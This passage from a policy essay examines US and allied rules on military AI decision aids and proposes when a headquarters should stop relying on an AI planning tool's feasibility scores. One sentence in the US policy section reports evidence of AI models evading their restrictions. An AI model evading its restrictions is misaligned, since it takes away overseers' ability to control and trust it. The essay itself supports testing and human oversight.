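The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, put speed first in its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered arrangements with suppliers to let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He also listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

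President Trump took a more cautious line in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to test it rigorously. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) attributes the change partly to evidence of AI models evading their restrictions and partly to disputes over how much control companies should have. But the memorandum also orders faster adoption, so a headquarters still has to balance speed against caution.

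Neither document sets out how much a commander may rely on a feasibility score. The June memorandum does make commanders accountable, but for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It also ordered that the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) be updated by early September, but the 2023 directive governs weapons, not software that helps staffs write plans.

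The United States had earlier led work on the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in which governments agreed that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration isn't legally binding, but 54 states had endorsed it by March 2024, according to the law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* recounts that work on the declaration stopped after the change of administration in 2025. That October, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported.

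The declaration's remedy is also weaker than it sounds, because lessons about AI have not reliably reduced automation bias in experiments. Practice with feedback has reduced it more, and a government could meet the commitment by providing such practice.

### Allied policy

Many American allies endorsed a newer text, *Pathways to Action*, at the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. They agreed that AI decision tools "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". *Pathways to Action* is also non-binding. It assigns legal and ethical responsibility to states and individuals rather than machines, and calls on governments to test systems for defined uses and update risk assessments as systems and conditions change.

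Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the pledge on the day, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45 endorsing states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia, but not the United States or China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

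Britain has the most detailed of these allied rules. The Ministry of Defence requires developers to demonstrate performance "to a level of confidence that is commensurate with the risk associated with failure". That supports requiring less evidence when the score is used to check fuel figures than when it is used to accept high risk. When AI supplements or replaces an existing method, including human judgment, staff must consider the standards that method already had to meet. However, the ministry describes the rulebook as an ideal end state, because many of the tools needed to apply it are still being developed.

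Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe worries in Westminster about Britain's dependence on American technology and call for mandatory testing. If British staffs use American models that change every few months, British testers will have to retest them on a schedule they don't control.

### When permission should lapse

A headquarters should decide before an operation which events would require it to stop relying on a score. Otherwise, officers will have to decide during the operation, when they most want an answer.

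When the model is updated, permission to use its scores for ranking or high-risk decisions should lapse until the new version has its own record. Frequent updates make that record hard to build. If a staff collects ten exercise results a week and the model changes every month, each version will have only about 40 results. For plans that succeed 70% of the time, that leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The January memorandum requires suppliers to make rapid updates possible, but a headquarters can keep using the tested version while it tests the new one. The June memorandum requires agencies to prevent suppliers from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval, but someone still has to tell the headquarters about any such change.

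The tool's track record in one theatre shouldn't support high-risk decisions in another, or against a different enemy. Staff can still use the tool to prompt questions and check arithmetic, provided they update the maps, vehicle data and other inputs. The same limits should apply after a major change in enemy tactics, even if the headquarters hasn't moved.

One failed attack isn't enough reason to suspend reliance on the tool. The staff could do so if 15 or fewer of the last 30 plans with a corrected score of 70% succeed. An accurate tool has about a 1.7% chance of failing this test. If the staff repeats it every month with 30 new plans, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is about 34%. That is tolerable if a suspension only means returning to less risky uses while someone investigates. Some failures should trigger a suspension immediately, such as an unexplained change to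 the software or a score that doesn't account for an impossible fuel requirement. The staff should also end high-risk use if the reviewers fail their test, even if the tool's scores are still accurate.

If an operational system behaves outside acceptable limits, the Ministry of Defence requires staff to take it out of use until the appropriate authority has reviewed it. For planning tools, that authority should be someone who doesn't need the score to get a plan approved. Staff also have to find any plans that relied on the suspended scores and have not yet begun. If the battalion is still waiting to cross the bridge, the commander should decide again without the score.
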